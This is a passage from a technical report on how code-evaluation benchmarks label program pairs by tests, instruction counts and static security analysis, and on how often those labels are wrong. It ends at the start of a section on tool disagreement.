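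In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched much harder for gaps in the tests. They first generated tests for code near the fix that existing tests didn't run. Then they had a model write incorrect patches that still passed every test, and wrote new tests to catch those. The added tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the 30 best agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

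The 2025 study found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and the 2026 study found them in 251 of the same 500. These counts depend on how hard the researchers look, and stricter tests aren't always fairer. The 2026 team found that its new tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' own patch, and had to correct those tests. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15%.

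Even the paper's main example is debatable. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The paper's test uses a non-string password, such as an integer, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the password to text. The developers' patch does convert it, but the paper's summary of the task doesn't mention non-string passwords.

### Right programs that fail

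A test that requires a detail the task doesn't specify will reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so any fix without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, the developers' fix for one mathematical function solved three problems, but the task describes only one.

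Wu and colleagues point out that 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because these tasks were selected for their difficulty. But even if the other 362 tasks are perfect, at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed, or about 82 of the 500 tasks. These tasks had already passed a human screening for exactly this fault.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. An over-narrow test can therefore favor a program from a model trained on the answer over an equally good program from a model that wasn't.

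OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements and weak tests. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

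Proving that a test is too narrow is harder than proving that it is too weak. One wrong program that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but when a program fails, somebody has to compare it with an informal description to find out whether the program or the test is at fault. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to detect narrow tests automatically. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task if both models answered no. On tasks with a known answer, this method caught 89% of the over-narrow ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro.

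They then checked the flags on SWE-bench Verified by running code. Claude loosened the flagged tasks' tests without seeing any agent's patch. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired program and accept both the developers' fix and existing patches that had passed the old tests. Of 2,186 patches by the top 30 agents that had failed only the tests for the fix, 61% passed the loosened tests.

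More programs pass looser tests whether or not the original tests were unfair, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests in 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. There, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between that and the 61% in flagged tasks suggests that many of the flags are right, but the 61% is an upper limit on how many of the failed patches in those tasks were correct. For example, one loosened test, meant to check for the path to a program called pylint, would accept any absolute path containing that name. The check also isn't fully independent, since Claude both flagged the tasks and rewrote the tests.

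Writing tests that avoid both kinds of error is difficult. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that has models write tests for 619 tasks and runs those tests on a large pool of patches. The best system's tests rejected the broken program and accepted the developers' fix on 59% of tasks. That figure fell to 9% when the tests also had to classify every sampled patch correctly. The patch labels come from the official tests, which can be wrong, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct judgments.

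### What the two errors do to a pair

A correctness pair usually contains one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Each verdict can be right or wrong, which gives four cases:

| | Failing program is really wrong | Failing program is really right |
|---|---|---|
| **Passing program is really right** | The label is correct | Both are right, so the pair is a tie |
| **Passing program is really wrong** | Both are wrong | The label is backwards |

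Weak tests alone can't reverse a label. They can only produce a pair in which both programs are wrong, and the one that passed may still be the less faulty. For a backwards label, the tests have to be too weak for one program and too narrow for the other. Ties are the likelier problem, and they put a ceiling on the score. If a share e of the pairs has no better program and a share r has backwards labels, a perfect judge who guesses on the ties can expect an accuracy of

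1 − e/2 − r.

If 10% of pairs are ties and 1% of labels are backwards, a judge who always identifies the more correct program can expect to score 94%, since it will match the label on only half of the ties and on none of the backwards pairs. A judge who scores higher has either been lucky or learned something about the tests.

For small tasks with clear instructions, the evidence for the "wrong" label is stronger than the evidence for the "correct" one, because anyone can run the failing input and check the output, but no input can prove that the other program is right. EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from CodePrefBench's human-written references, so those references can't fail the generated tests, and passing isn't evidence that they are correct. Their labels depend on how carefully people wrote and checked them. The evidence is weaker still in CodeJudgeBench, where a model wrote the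 "correct" program and it has only passed the tests.

The "wrong" label can lose this advantage when most of the programs are right. Suppose the tests pass 20% of wrong programs and fail 5% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 programs are right, 425 fail, and 94% of those are wrong. Of the 575 that pass, 83% are right. If a better model writes 900 right programs out of 1,000, only 125 fail, and 45 of those are right. A "wrong" label is then accurate 64% of the time, and a "correct" label is accurate 98% of the time.

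The numbers in that example are invented, but something similar may have happened on SWE-bench Verified. The average scores that Aggarwal and Hu report imply that the top 30 agents had roughly 3,800 failures in total. The looser tests accepted 1,331 of these, or about 35%. The stricter tests of SWE-ABS rejected about 20% of the passes in a similar group of agents. Both figures probably overstate the errors, but a benchmark maker who builds pairs from strong agents' output should still check the failures at least as carefully as the passes.

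### Pairs that people or models get wrong

CodePrefBench's small tasks are closer to the favorable case, and some show why a test is useful even when the programs are short enough to read. In the palindrome pair from the previous section, both programs look for a palindrome at the end of the string and then add mirrored letters. Given "cata", the program that searches from the left finds "ata" first and returns "catac". The one that searches from the right stops at the final "a" and returns "catatac", which is a palindrome but not the shortest. Both programs return "catac" for "cat", so both would pass a test that used only that word. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study consistently chose the correct program for this pair, unlike the two models.

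In another pair, part of the task is to count certain lower-case letters. All three developers overlooked the words "lower-case" and chose the wrong program, while every model noticed them. A test whose input includes suitable capital letters would catch the mistake. The programs in a third pair behave differently only when the input is zero. The developers couldn't tell them apart, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 both chose the wrong one after raising irrelevant points.

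These examples are hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of mistake occurs. But they suggest that people and models overlook different things. The developers missed details in the instruction or at the edges of the input range, while the models made mistakes when they had to trace the code from start to finish. Running a test avoids both kinds of mistake, provided that somebody has thought of the right input.

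### Code that tests can't run

Tests can't judge a program that won't start, and many programs are fragments of something larger. For example, one commit in Liu and colleagues' training data changes a class that converts files to PDF. The file begins by importing other modules from its project, so it stops at the first line when run alone. A developer can still see that the change replaces typed-out format names with shared constants.

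Complete programs can still need particular hardware or software versions, and Liu and colleagues note that these are hard to work out from the code. Even when the requirements are known, installing everything can be too much work just to compare one pair of programs. Running many programs also takes time. The UTBoost team needed 300 hours on cloud servers to evaluate patches for SWE-bench.

The environment can also change a test's result. OpenAI lists the operating system and the Python version among the causes of false failures in the original SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says the research group uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. These tasks come from well-maintained projects, and people have already screened their tests, so ordinary code is likely to cause more environment problems.

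One safeguard is to run the reference solution in the same environment. If it also fails, the setup or the test is at fault, and the candidate's failure can't count against it. Aggarwal and Hu did this with their loosened tests and also reran the original tests to confirm that each published failure still occurred. For a fragment without a reference or a working project around it, a tester can write stand-ins for the missing modules, but a failure may then come from the stand-ins instead of the program.

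## Efficiency judged by counting instructions

Tests can show that two programs both give the right output, but not which one is faster. Timing the programs gives results that vary from run to run, so some benchmarks instead count the machine instructions each program executes and label the program with fewer as better. CodePrefBench uses this method to label its 352 efficiency pairs.

### From instructions to seconds

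A processor works in clock cycles. At 3 gigahertz it completes three billion of them per second, so each one lasts a third of a nanosecond. The time it spends on a program is

CPU time = instruction count × cycles per instruction × cycle time.

A program that executes 3 billion instructions at an average of 0.5 cycles each needs 1.5 billion cycles, which take half a second at 3 gigahertz. The average can be below one because modern processors work on several instructions at once.

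Processors have hardware counters that count events such as completed instructions. On Linux, programs read these counters through the kernel's perf_event interface, and a command-line tool called perf prints the total when a program finishes. For example, `perf stat -e instructions python solution.py` runs a Python file and reports how many instructions that took. Linux can keep a separate total for each process, so other programs add almost nothing to it.

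For a Python file, the total includes the instructions used by the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Starting the interpreter takes millions of instructions, which would far outnumber those of a small function. EvalPerf, the source of CodePrefBench's efficiency pairs, therefore reads the counter at two points in a running program and takes the difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which introduced EvalPerf, reports that repeated counts differ by a few hundred instructions at most, while most of the benchmark's computations can take billions.

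### How steady the counts are

The best evidence on stability comes from Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, a benchmark of efficient Python code. They ran the reference solutions of four task collections twelve times each, dropped the highest and lowest results, and computed the relative standard deviation of the other ten (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They also calculated the correlation between instruction count and execution time:

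| | HumanEval | MBPP | Code Contests | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in count | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Variation in time | 5.65% | 5.31% | 2.37% | 2.47% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Instruction counts are roughly a thousand times steadier than running times. One run is enough to detect a 1% difference in instructions, while detecting a 1% difference in time takes many repetitions.

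Peng and colleagues conclude that instruction count can replace execution time. Their stability figures are convincing, but their correlations are weaker evidence. HumanEval and MBPP have only one reference solution per task, so their correlations don't show how well the count ranks solutions to the same task. A program that executes a thousand times more instructions than another will nearly always take longer. If the tasks differ that much in size, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the program with the lower count is often the slower of two similar programs. Code Contests and APPS have dozens of solutions per task, and their correlations are slightly lower. A better test of labels for program pairs would be the correlation among solutions to a single task.

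### When fewer instructions take longer

Peng and colleagues argue that only the instruction count depends on the program, because cycles per instruction and cycle time depend on the machine. This is reasonable for cycle time but wrong for cycles per instruction, which depends on both the program and the machine.

Suppose Program C executes 1.0 billion instructions at 0.5 cycles each, and Program D executes 0.8 billion at 1.0 cycle each. C needs 0.5 billion cycles and D needs 0.8 billion. At 3 gigahertz, C takes 0.17 seconds and D takes 0.27 seconds. D would rank as more efficient by instruction count, although it takes 60% longer to run.

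Memory access is a common reason for such a difference. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Loading a number from the cache takes a few cycles, but loading it from main memory can take hundreds. Adding up a large table takes about the same number of instructions whether the program goes by row or by column. But if the table is stored by rows, going down the columns means jumping to data that isn't in the cache, so the program spends much of its time waiting for main memory.

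Branches also affect running time. When a program reaches an `if`, the processor predicts which branch the program will take and starts on the next instructions before it has evaluated the condition. A wrong prediction wastes that work, so the same loop can run faster on sorted data, where the branches are easier to predict.

Vector instructions cause a different distortion, because each one does the same operation on several numbers. A loop that adds eight numbers at a time executes about an eighth as many instructions, but it won't run eight times faster if it has to wait for the numbers from memory. The program with the lower count is usually still faster in this case, but by a smaller margin than the counts suggest.

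Differences in cycles per instruction matter less when the gap in instruction counts is larger. A program that executes a fraction r of another's instructions is faster as long as its cycles per instruction are less than 1/r times the other's. In the example, r is 0.8, so D would be faster than C if it took less than 1.25 times as many cycles per instruction, but it takes twice as many and is slower. If D executed only a tenth of C's instructions, it would be faster as long as it took less than ten times as many cycles per instruction.

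Python probably makes reversals rarer. The interpreter accounts for most of the instructions an ordinary Python program executes, whatever the program is for, so cycles per instruction should vary less than among compiled programs. This may partly explain the high correlations in COFFE. This reasoning applies less to programs that do their computation in compiled libraries such as NumPy.

### What the count leaves out

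A program executes almost no instructions while it waits for a disk or a server. Peng and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because outside delays don't change the count. But a program can also cause delays itself. Code that sends a thousand small database queries, one after another, may spend nearly all its time waiting for replies, and its instruction count will reflect little of that time.

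Conversely, a program can run faster without executing fewer instructions. Splitting a calculation among eight processor cores can cut the time to almost an eighth, while the total number of instructions stays the same or rises slightly. The main processor's count also leaves out work done on a graphics processor (GPU), and it doesn't measure memory use. A program can save instructions by storing a huge table of precomputed answers, then fail on a machine without enough memory.

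Benchmarks that cover such code measure time instead. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfCodeBench*, assembled 1,854 optimization tasks in six programming languages, including code for GPUs, parallel programs and programs whose speed depends on the cache. Each task has a slow baseline and a faster expert version, and the score depends on the median run time:

score = (baseline time − model's time) / (baseline time − expert's time),

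with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's version 2 and the model's 4, the model scores 0.75. An incorrect program scores 0. The models they tested in spring 2026 fell behind the experts most clearly on parallel programs and GPU code, which are the tasks where an instruction count would be least useful.

Memory use has to be measured separately from run time. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) collected 102 optimizations that developers had made to three Python data libraries and measured run time, peak memory and average memory over the run. The developers' changes measurably improved run time in 93.1% of the tasks and peak memory in 70.6%. Three earlier benchmarks of whole projects, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, measure only run time and would miss the memory savings.

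### Timing and simulation

Timing a program with an ordinary clock includes waiting, parallel work and slow memory, but the measurements are noisy. Peng and colleagues cite a finding by Shypula and colleagues, who made the PIE benchmark, that two timings of the same program in the same environment can differ by a factor of 1.91. Short runs are the worst affected. Liu, Xie and colleagues timed each of their sample programs five times on an otherwise idle desktop computer, and the relative variation was still larger for programs that finished quickly.

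Careful repetition can overcome much of the noise in timing, but it takes far longer than reading an instruction counter once. Sarıkayak and colleagues run each program until its times settle, then keep measuring until the estimated average is precise enough. They repeat this in several fresh containers (isolated copies of the software environment), because conditions differ between containers as well as within them. They accept an improvement only if it is at least twice as large as the noise.

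PIE, which tests how well models speed up C++ programs, avoids timing noise by running the programs in gem5, a processor simulator. The simulated results are the same on any computer, and researchers can simulate processors they don't own. A detailed simulation also models caches and branch prediction, so it can reflect differences in cycles per instruction. But Liu, Xie and colleagues point out that simulation is often much slower than running the program, doesn't necessarily match real performance, and is awkward to set up for interpreted languages such as Python.

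*SysLLMatic* (2025), a system that uses language models to optimize software, counts cycles instead of instructions, using `perf stat -e cycles`. A cycle count would correctly put Program C ahead of Program D. It still leaves out time spent waiting for a disk, and it varies more between runs than an instruction count because the number of cache misses varies. *SysLLMatic* also records elapsed time, peak memory, throughput and energy use, which sensibly avoids depending on any one measure.

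### How EvalPerf finds costly inputs

Whichever measure a benchmark uses, the input has to give the programs enough work to show a difference in efficiency. On a list of four items, a good algorithm and a bad one take about the same time. A large input isn't always enough, either. A function that tests whether a number is prime will reject most large numbers quickly, because half are even and many others have small divisors, but it takes much longer on large primes.

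EvalPerf builds its tasks as follows:

1. Collect correct solutions. For each of the 563 tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, 21 open language models wrote 50 programs each. After testing, 342 tasks had at least ten correct solutions.
2. Write a generator. A language model reads the task's reference solution, works out what kind of input would be slow, and writes a function that takes a scale number and returns such an input. Writing out the input directly wouldn't work, because a list of a million numbers doesn't fit in the model's context window.
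3. Double the scale until one of the correct solutions takes 20 seconds or uses 16 gigabytes of memory. The largest input within those limits becomes the test.
4. Drop tasks that are too light. Every solution must execute more than 10,000 instructions, which is roughly what it takes to print "hello world".
5. Group the solutions by instruction count and keep only tasks with at least four groups.

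The power-of-two functions from the first section would almost certainly fail step 4 on ordinary numbers, since one of them does only three operations.

For step 5, the solutions are in order from slowest to fastest, with counts t₁, t₂ and so on. A new group starts after solution i if

(tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁) / tᵢ > 0.20 + √(10,000 / tᵢ).

At a million instructions, the next solution has to execute at least 30% fewer instructions to start a new group, while at a billion, 20.3% fewer is enough. The rule requires larger gaps in short runs because noise matters more there.

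This procedure left 121 tasks. When Liu, Xie and colleagues applied the same filters with EvalPlus's most demanding correctness tests, only 25 remained. Most of the excluded tasks had inputs heavy enough to pass step 4 but too few distinct groups of solutions.

The grouping rule also makes it somewhat less likely that the program with fewer instructions is slower because it needs more cycles per instruction. EvalPerf keeps the slowest solution from each group as a reference, so each reference executes less than 80% of the instructions of the one before it. Liu and colleagues took CodePrefBench's pairs from this list at a step size of three. If that means the two programs are three groups apart, the better one executes less than 0.8³, or 51%, of the other's instructions. It would need nearly twice as many cycles per instruction to be slower. This could happen if, for example, it used memory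 much more heavily, but it should be uncommon among Python programs for the same small task.

### Scoring a new program

EvalPerf scores a new program by comparing it with the references on the same machine. Let tᵢ be the count for reference i and rᵢ the share of the sampled solutions that are in its group or a slower one. For a new program with count t*, the Differential Performance Score is

DPS = max({0} ∪ {rᵢ : tᵢ > t*}).

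In other words, it is the share that belongs to the fastest reference the new program beats. Suppose a task has four groups:

| Group | Share of solutions | Cumulative share | Reference's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 8.0 billion |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 5.0 billion |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 2.0 billion |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0.5 billion |

A new program that executes 1.5 billion instructions beats the first three references and scores 90%. A normalised version of the score ignores how many solutions are in each group and gives the program 3/4, or 75%. Models can rank differently on the two scores. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest ordinary score, but DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, a much smaller model, had a higher normalised score. GPT-4 Turbo's programs were faster than most, while DeepSeekCoder's were more often in the fastest groups.

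Liu, Xie and colleagues designed this score to replace average speedup, which a single task can dominate. If one model's programs run at half the speed of another's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one task, the average speedup is

(99 × 0.5 + 100) / 100 = 1.495.

The ordinary average makes the model look about 50% faster, although its programs are slower on 99 of 100 tasks. This is a problem with the ordinary average more than with speedups. The geometric mean, which multiplies the hundred ratios and takes the hundredth root, would give 0.53.

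In COFFE's results, too, the ranking of two models depends on the measure. On small functions, GPT-4o had an average speedup of 8.28 over the best reference solutions, and DeepSeek Coder V2 had 2.53. But DeepSeek Coder V2 more often produced a correct program that beat the reference, 47.0% of the time against 44.6%.

DPS is also stable across machines. Liu, Xie and colleagues scored three models on two desktops, a workstation and a server, and the relative variation was at most 0.4%. GPT-4's score ranged from 89.9 to 90.7. Absolute counts can differ between machines, but the references' counts change along with the new program's, so its position relative to them hardly changes. All four computers had Intel or AMD processors from the same broad family, so the result may not carry over to a different kind of chip. The result also shows only that the score is repeatable, not that instruction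 counts put programs in the same order as running times.

### COFFE's efficient@k

Peng and colleagues wanted one number for correctness and efficiency together. They took the formula for pass@k from the previous section and changed what counts as a success:

efficient@k = 1 − C(n − c_f, k) / C(n, k).

Here c_f is how many of a model's n programs for a task are correct and execute fewer instructions than the best reference solution. If 10 of a model's 20 programs are correct and 4 of those 10 beat the reference, pass@1 is 50% and efficient@1 is 20%.

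The test inputs come from a method similar to EvalPerf's. A language model writes expressions or short functions that produce large inputs, along with checks that reject invalid ones. Peng and colleagues then keep the five inputs per task that take the most instructions to process.

The models of 2024 scored much lower under this stricter standard. GPT-4o fell from 90.8% pass@1 to 43.0% efficient@1 on complete programs, and from 77.6% to 44.6% on single functions. Peng and colleagues infer that models are worse at writing efficient programs than efficient functions. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because each function has one reference solution while the complete programs have 67 on average, and beating the best of 67 is harder than beating a single one.

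Efficient@k also has no minimum margin. A program that saves 0.1% of the instructions is scored as a full success, and instruction counts are steady enough to detect such a saving reliably. No user would notice the saving, and a small increase in cycles per instruction could easily make the program slower despite it. EvalPerf's 20% gaps make it a safer source of labels for pairs of programs.

### The winner can depend on the input

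Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, criticise EvalPerf's generators for concentrating on input size, since a large input can still be easy to process. Their example is quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but can become very slow when the list is in reverse order.

WEDGE starts with two similar inputs, one of which makes the program run much longer. A language model compares the two runs, writes down a condition that seems to cause the slowness, such as "this list is in descending order", and inserts a check for it into the program. A fuzzer, a tool that tries huge numbers of modified inputs, then searches for inputs that satisfy the check. The WEDGE paper, which also measures efficiency by counting instructions, reports that the resulting inputs were 84.5% more demanding than those from EvalPerf's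 method.

Which of two programs is labelled more efficient can depend on the input. Insertion sort makes 999 comparisons on a list of 1,000 items that is already in order, and 499,500 if the list is in reverse. Merge sort makes about 5,000 in either case. So insertion sort is better for nearly sorted lists, and merge sort is better when the lists could be in any order. EvalPlus' *EvalPerf Dataset* has a single computationally demanding input for each task. An efficiency label in CodePrefBench therefore means that one program executes fewer instructions on that input, and a judge who correctly prefers the other program for everyday inputs would be marked wrong.

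Developers also use instruction counts to train models. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Alibaba's Qwen team in which a model writes several programs for each task. The slowest correct program receives a reward of 1.0 and the fastest up to 2.0, based on the logarithm of the instruction count. A wrong program receives nothing or a penalty. Adding inputs that separate fast algorithms from slow ones raised a 7-billion-parameter model's efficiency score on Mercury, a benchmark of coding-interview problems, from 76.9 to 79.2, but its share of correct programs fell from 90.7% to 87.5%. The training also does not encourage a model to avoid cache misses or save memory, because neither affects the reward.

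### The 2026 re-examination of four benchmarks

In July 2026 a study found that most of the supposedly fast programs in four popular benchmarks aren't measurably faster. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, examined 1,538 Python tasks from EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task has an ordinary reference solution and an optimized one. They ran both 30 times on the benchmark's tests and used a standard statistical test to check whether the optimized version was faster:

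| Benchmark | Tasks | Significantly faster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| Enamel | 164 | 11 | 6.7% |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 | 13.6% |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 | 4.3% |
| Total | 1,538 | 94 | 6.11% |

The statistical test has a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally fast programs, so about 77 of the 1,538 could have been significant by luck. Luck doesn't explain the 94 significant results, because lucky results would mostly show small or medium effects, and 92 of the 94 were large. A "large" effect here means that the optimized program was consistently better, whatever the margin. The average improvement on the significant tasks ranged from 6.6% to 27.1% across benchmarks.

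If the other 1,444 pairs were really ties with random noise, there should have been dozens of lucky results, but there were almost none. In many of these pairs, the "fast" version may have been slower, or the clock may have been too coarse to separate the two. Le and colleagues also put a task in the non-significant group if a run timed out or the optimized version failed tests that the ordinary one passed, so the group mixes several kinds of outcome.

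To find out why so few differences appeared, two of the researchers compared the code by hand in a sample of 308 non-significant tasks. In 15 tasks the two solutions were identical. In another 84 the changes, such as shorter variable names, couldn't be expected to affect speed. The remaining 209 had a real change of algorithm or data structure, but the tests were too easy to reveal its effect. In one Enamel task, the program must check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every triple and the optimized one needs only about n² steps for n numbers, but the longest list in the tests has six numbers.

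They then had language models write tests with larger inputs for 1,345 of the non-significant tasks, leaving out the 99 from the sample that had no meaningful change. The optimized version was significantly faster in 323 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1's tests and in 342 with GPT-4o's. When COFFE's test generator was applied to the same tasks with the same two models, the optimized version was significantly faster in only 27 and 6 tasks, respectively.

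Harder tests also revealed more speedups by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a much larger gap between the two models. Claude's programs were significantly faster than the ordinary solutions on 150 of the 1,538 tasks with the original tests, and on 680 or 698 with the harder ones. For Gemini, the number rose from 80 to 274 or 262.

### Which inputs the study ran for EvalPerf

EvalPerf's 13.6% is surprisingly low for a benchmark whose inputs are supposed to require heavy computation. According to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, the released version has 118 tasks, as in the study, each with a performance-challenging input. Le and colleagues say they used the benchmark's own inputs, and they suggest that computationally demanding inputs explain why EvalPerf did better than the other three benchmarks.

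One of Le and colleagues' examples, however, is an EvalPerf task that asks for the frequency of each item in a nested list. The ordinary solution goes through the whole list again for every item, while the optimized one counts everything in a single pass. They explain that the difference didn't show because the test suite has "only small nested lists". That describes the correctness tests from MBPP, where the task originated, whereas EvalPerf's own input should be as large as its time and memory limits allowed. So they probably ran the correctness tests, at least for this task, although they don't state this outright.

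The new tests support that explanation. They revealed a significant difference in 37 or 38 of the 97 EvalPerf tasks that Le and colleagues retested, so many of the fast programs were indeed faster with a large enough workload. Including the original 16, about 45% of the benchmark's tasks showed a significant difference.

The programs may also differ from those in CodePrefBench. Le and colleagues took their ordinary solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, which are human-written. They describe EvalPerf's fast versions as human-optimized, but Liu, Xie and colleagues got those versions by sampling language models. CodePrefBench compares a slower model-written program with a faster one, and the slower one may be much less efficient than the human solution. If the human solution was already fast, comparing it with a model's best program could show no difference, even on an input that requires a lot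 of computation.

### What this means for labels made by counting

The study behind the 13.6% figure measured a different quantity, probably on different inputs, for different pairs of programs, so the figure doesn't estimate how many of CodePrefBench's 352 efficiency labels are right. For example, two programs can take the same time on a six-item list even though one executes twice as many instructions as the other on a list of a million items.

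The finding narrows what the labels mean. A programmer whose lists never have more than ten items may have no reason to care which program CodePrefBench marks as better, and might reasonably choose the more readable one. The finding is a bigger problem for anyone who builds pairs from EffiBench or Mercury and assumes that the version marked "fast" is better. About a third of the sampled tasks across the four benchmarks had no meaningful change, so some of those pairs would be ties in which one program is labeled the winner.

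Timing the 352 CodePrefBench pairs on their own computationally demanding inputs, with 30 runs each, would show directly how often the program with fewer instructions finishes first. That program would probably finish first in most pairs, because the gaps in instruction count are large. The exceptions would be worth examining for heavy memory use or calls to compiled libraries.

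## Security judged by static analysis

A program is secure if nobody can use it to do harm. Benchmark makers can't check this directly because it depends on every attack anyone might think of, but they can scan the program's text with static analysis or run a particular attack to see whether it works (an exploit test). CodePrefBench uses static analysis to label its 207 security pairs.

### How an analyser flags code

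*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) distinguishes weaknesses from vulnerabilities. A weakness is a kind of defect, such as passing unchecked text to a command line, and a vulnerability is a specific instance of one that an attacker can exploit. Many analysers label their findings with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weaknesses.

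A rule-based analyser typically turns a program into a tree of statements, calls and arguments, then compares each part with its rules. Every match produces an alert that gives the line and the rule. One rule might flag every call to `os.popen`, while another flags `subprocess.run` only when its `shell` argument is true. Bandit and Semgrep work largely like this. GitHub's CodeQL can also trace data from a source, such as a web form, to a sensitive operation, such as a database query, and report paths where the data is never checked.

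Static analysis rules can miss unsafe code and flag safe code. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CodeQL. Before a program sends a user to another web address, it should check that the address belongs to a trusted site. Some programmers only check whether the address contains the trusted name, which is unsafe because an attacker's address can contain it too. The CodeQL rule matches common ways of writing this shortcut. It caught two unsafe programs, but missed two others with slightly different code and flagged one safe program.

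Static analysis is popular despite such errors. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that it takes few resources to run and gives the same result every time. Developers therefore use it to evaluate models and as a reward signal in training.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

*Precision* is the share of flagged programs that are really insecure. *Recall* is the share of insecure programs that the analyser flags. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured both on BaxBench, a benchmark that starts model-written web applications and attacks them. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote 166 working applications over three runs of the tasks. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

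| | An attack succeeded | No attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 46 | 63 |

precision = 22 / (22 + 35) = 38.6%

recall = 22 / (22 + 46) = 32.4%

Precision means little without the base rate, which is the share of all the applications that are exploitable. The base rate here is 68 out of 166, or 41.0%, so a flagged application was slightly less likely to be exploitable than one picked at random. One likely reason is that a Semgrep rule flags servers that accept connections from other machines, which BaxBench requires because its tests couldn't reach the server otherwise.

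If a benchmark labels unflagged programs "secure", the label's accuracy is the share of those programs that really are secure. In this table, 63 of the 109 unflagged programs (58%) were secure, compared with 59% of all programs, so the absence of an alert carried no information either.

The analysers also did poorly on two other benchmarks. SecEvalPlus includes many weaknesses that have no recognisable pattern in the code. Depending on the model, 62% to 87% of working programs failed a security test, and the analysers flagged only 4% to 6% of these failing programs. RiskyPy's tasks were chosen because analysers flag typical solutions to them, so recall was 80% to 94%. But precision was only 48% to 61%, barely above the base rate of 46% to 58%.

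### CyberSecEval's detector

The vulnerable programs in CodePrefBench come from CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the benchmark's Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for 50 kinds of weakness in eight languages. Some rules use Semgrep, and some use weggli, a similar tool for C and C++. Others are regular expressions, which match plain text and so work on incomplete code.

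The researchers used the detector to find insecure lines in open-source projects and a language model to turn those lines into programming tasks. They then ran the same detector on the programs that models wrote for those tasks. To measure the detector's accuracy, they labelled 50 model-written programs per language by hand. Overall precision was 96% and recall was 79%.

The paper also reports that models suggested vulnerable code in 30% of the tests on average. If the detector flags 30 programs out of 100, about 29 of those are insecure at 96% precision. At 79% recall, it misses about 8 other insecure programs, or about 11% of the 70 it didn't flag.

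These figures are far better than BaxBench's, partly because they measure something different. Bhatt and colleagues designed the detector to find insecure coding practices, not specific vulnerabilities. An alert can therefore be correct even if nobody could attack the program, whereas BaxBench counts only successful attacks. The tasks also come from code that the same rules had flagged, so they tend to elicit the weaknesses that the detector covers. The detector's recall is probably lower on other code.

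When Peng and colleagues reran the associated analysers on 1,916 vulnerable samples in CyberSecEval, only 562 (29%) were flagged again. They attribute this to syntax errors and missing dependencies in the incomplete snippets. The figure covers all the languages, so the rate for Python alone could differ. But if an analyser no longer flags the original snippet, its failure to flag a rewritten version is no evidence that the rewrite fixed anything.

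### The verdict depends on the tool

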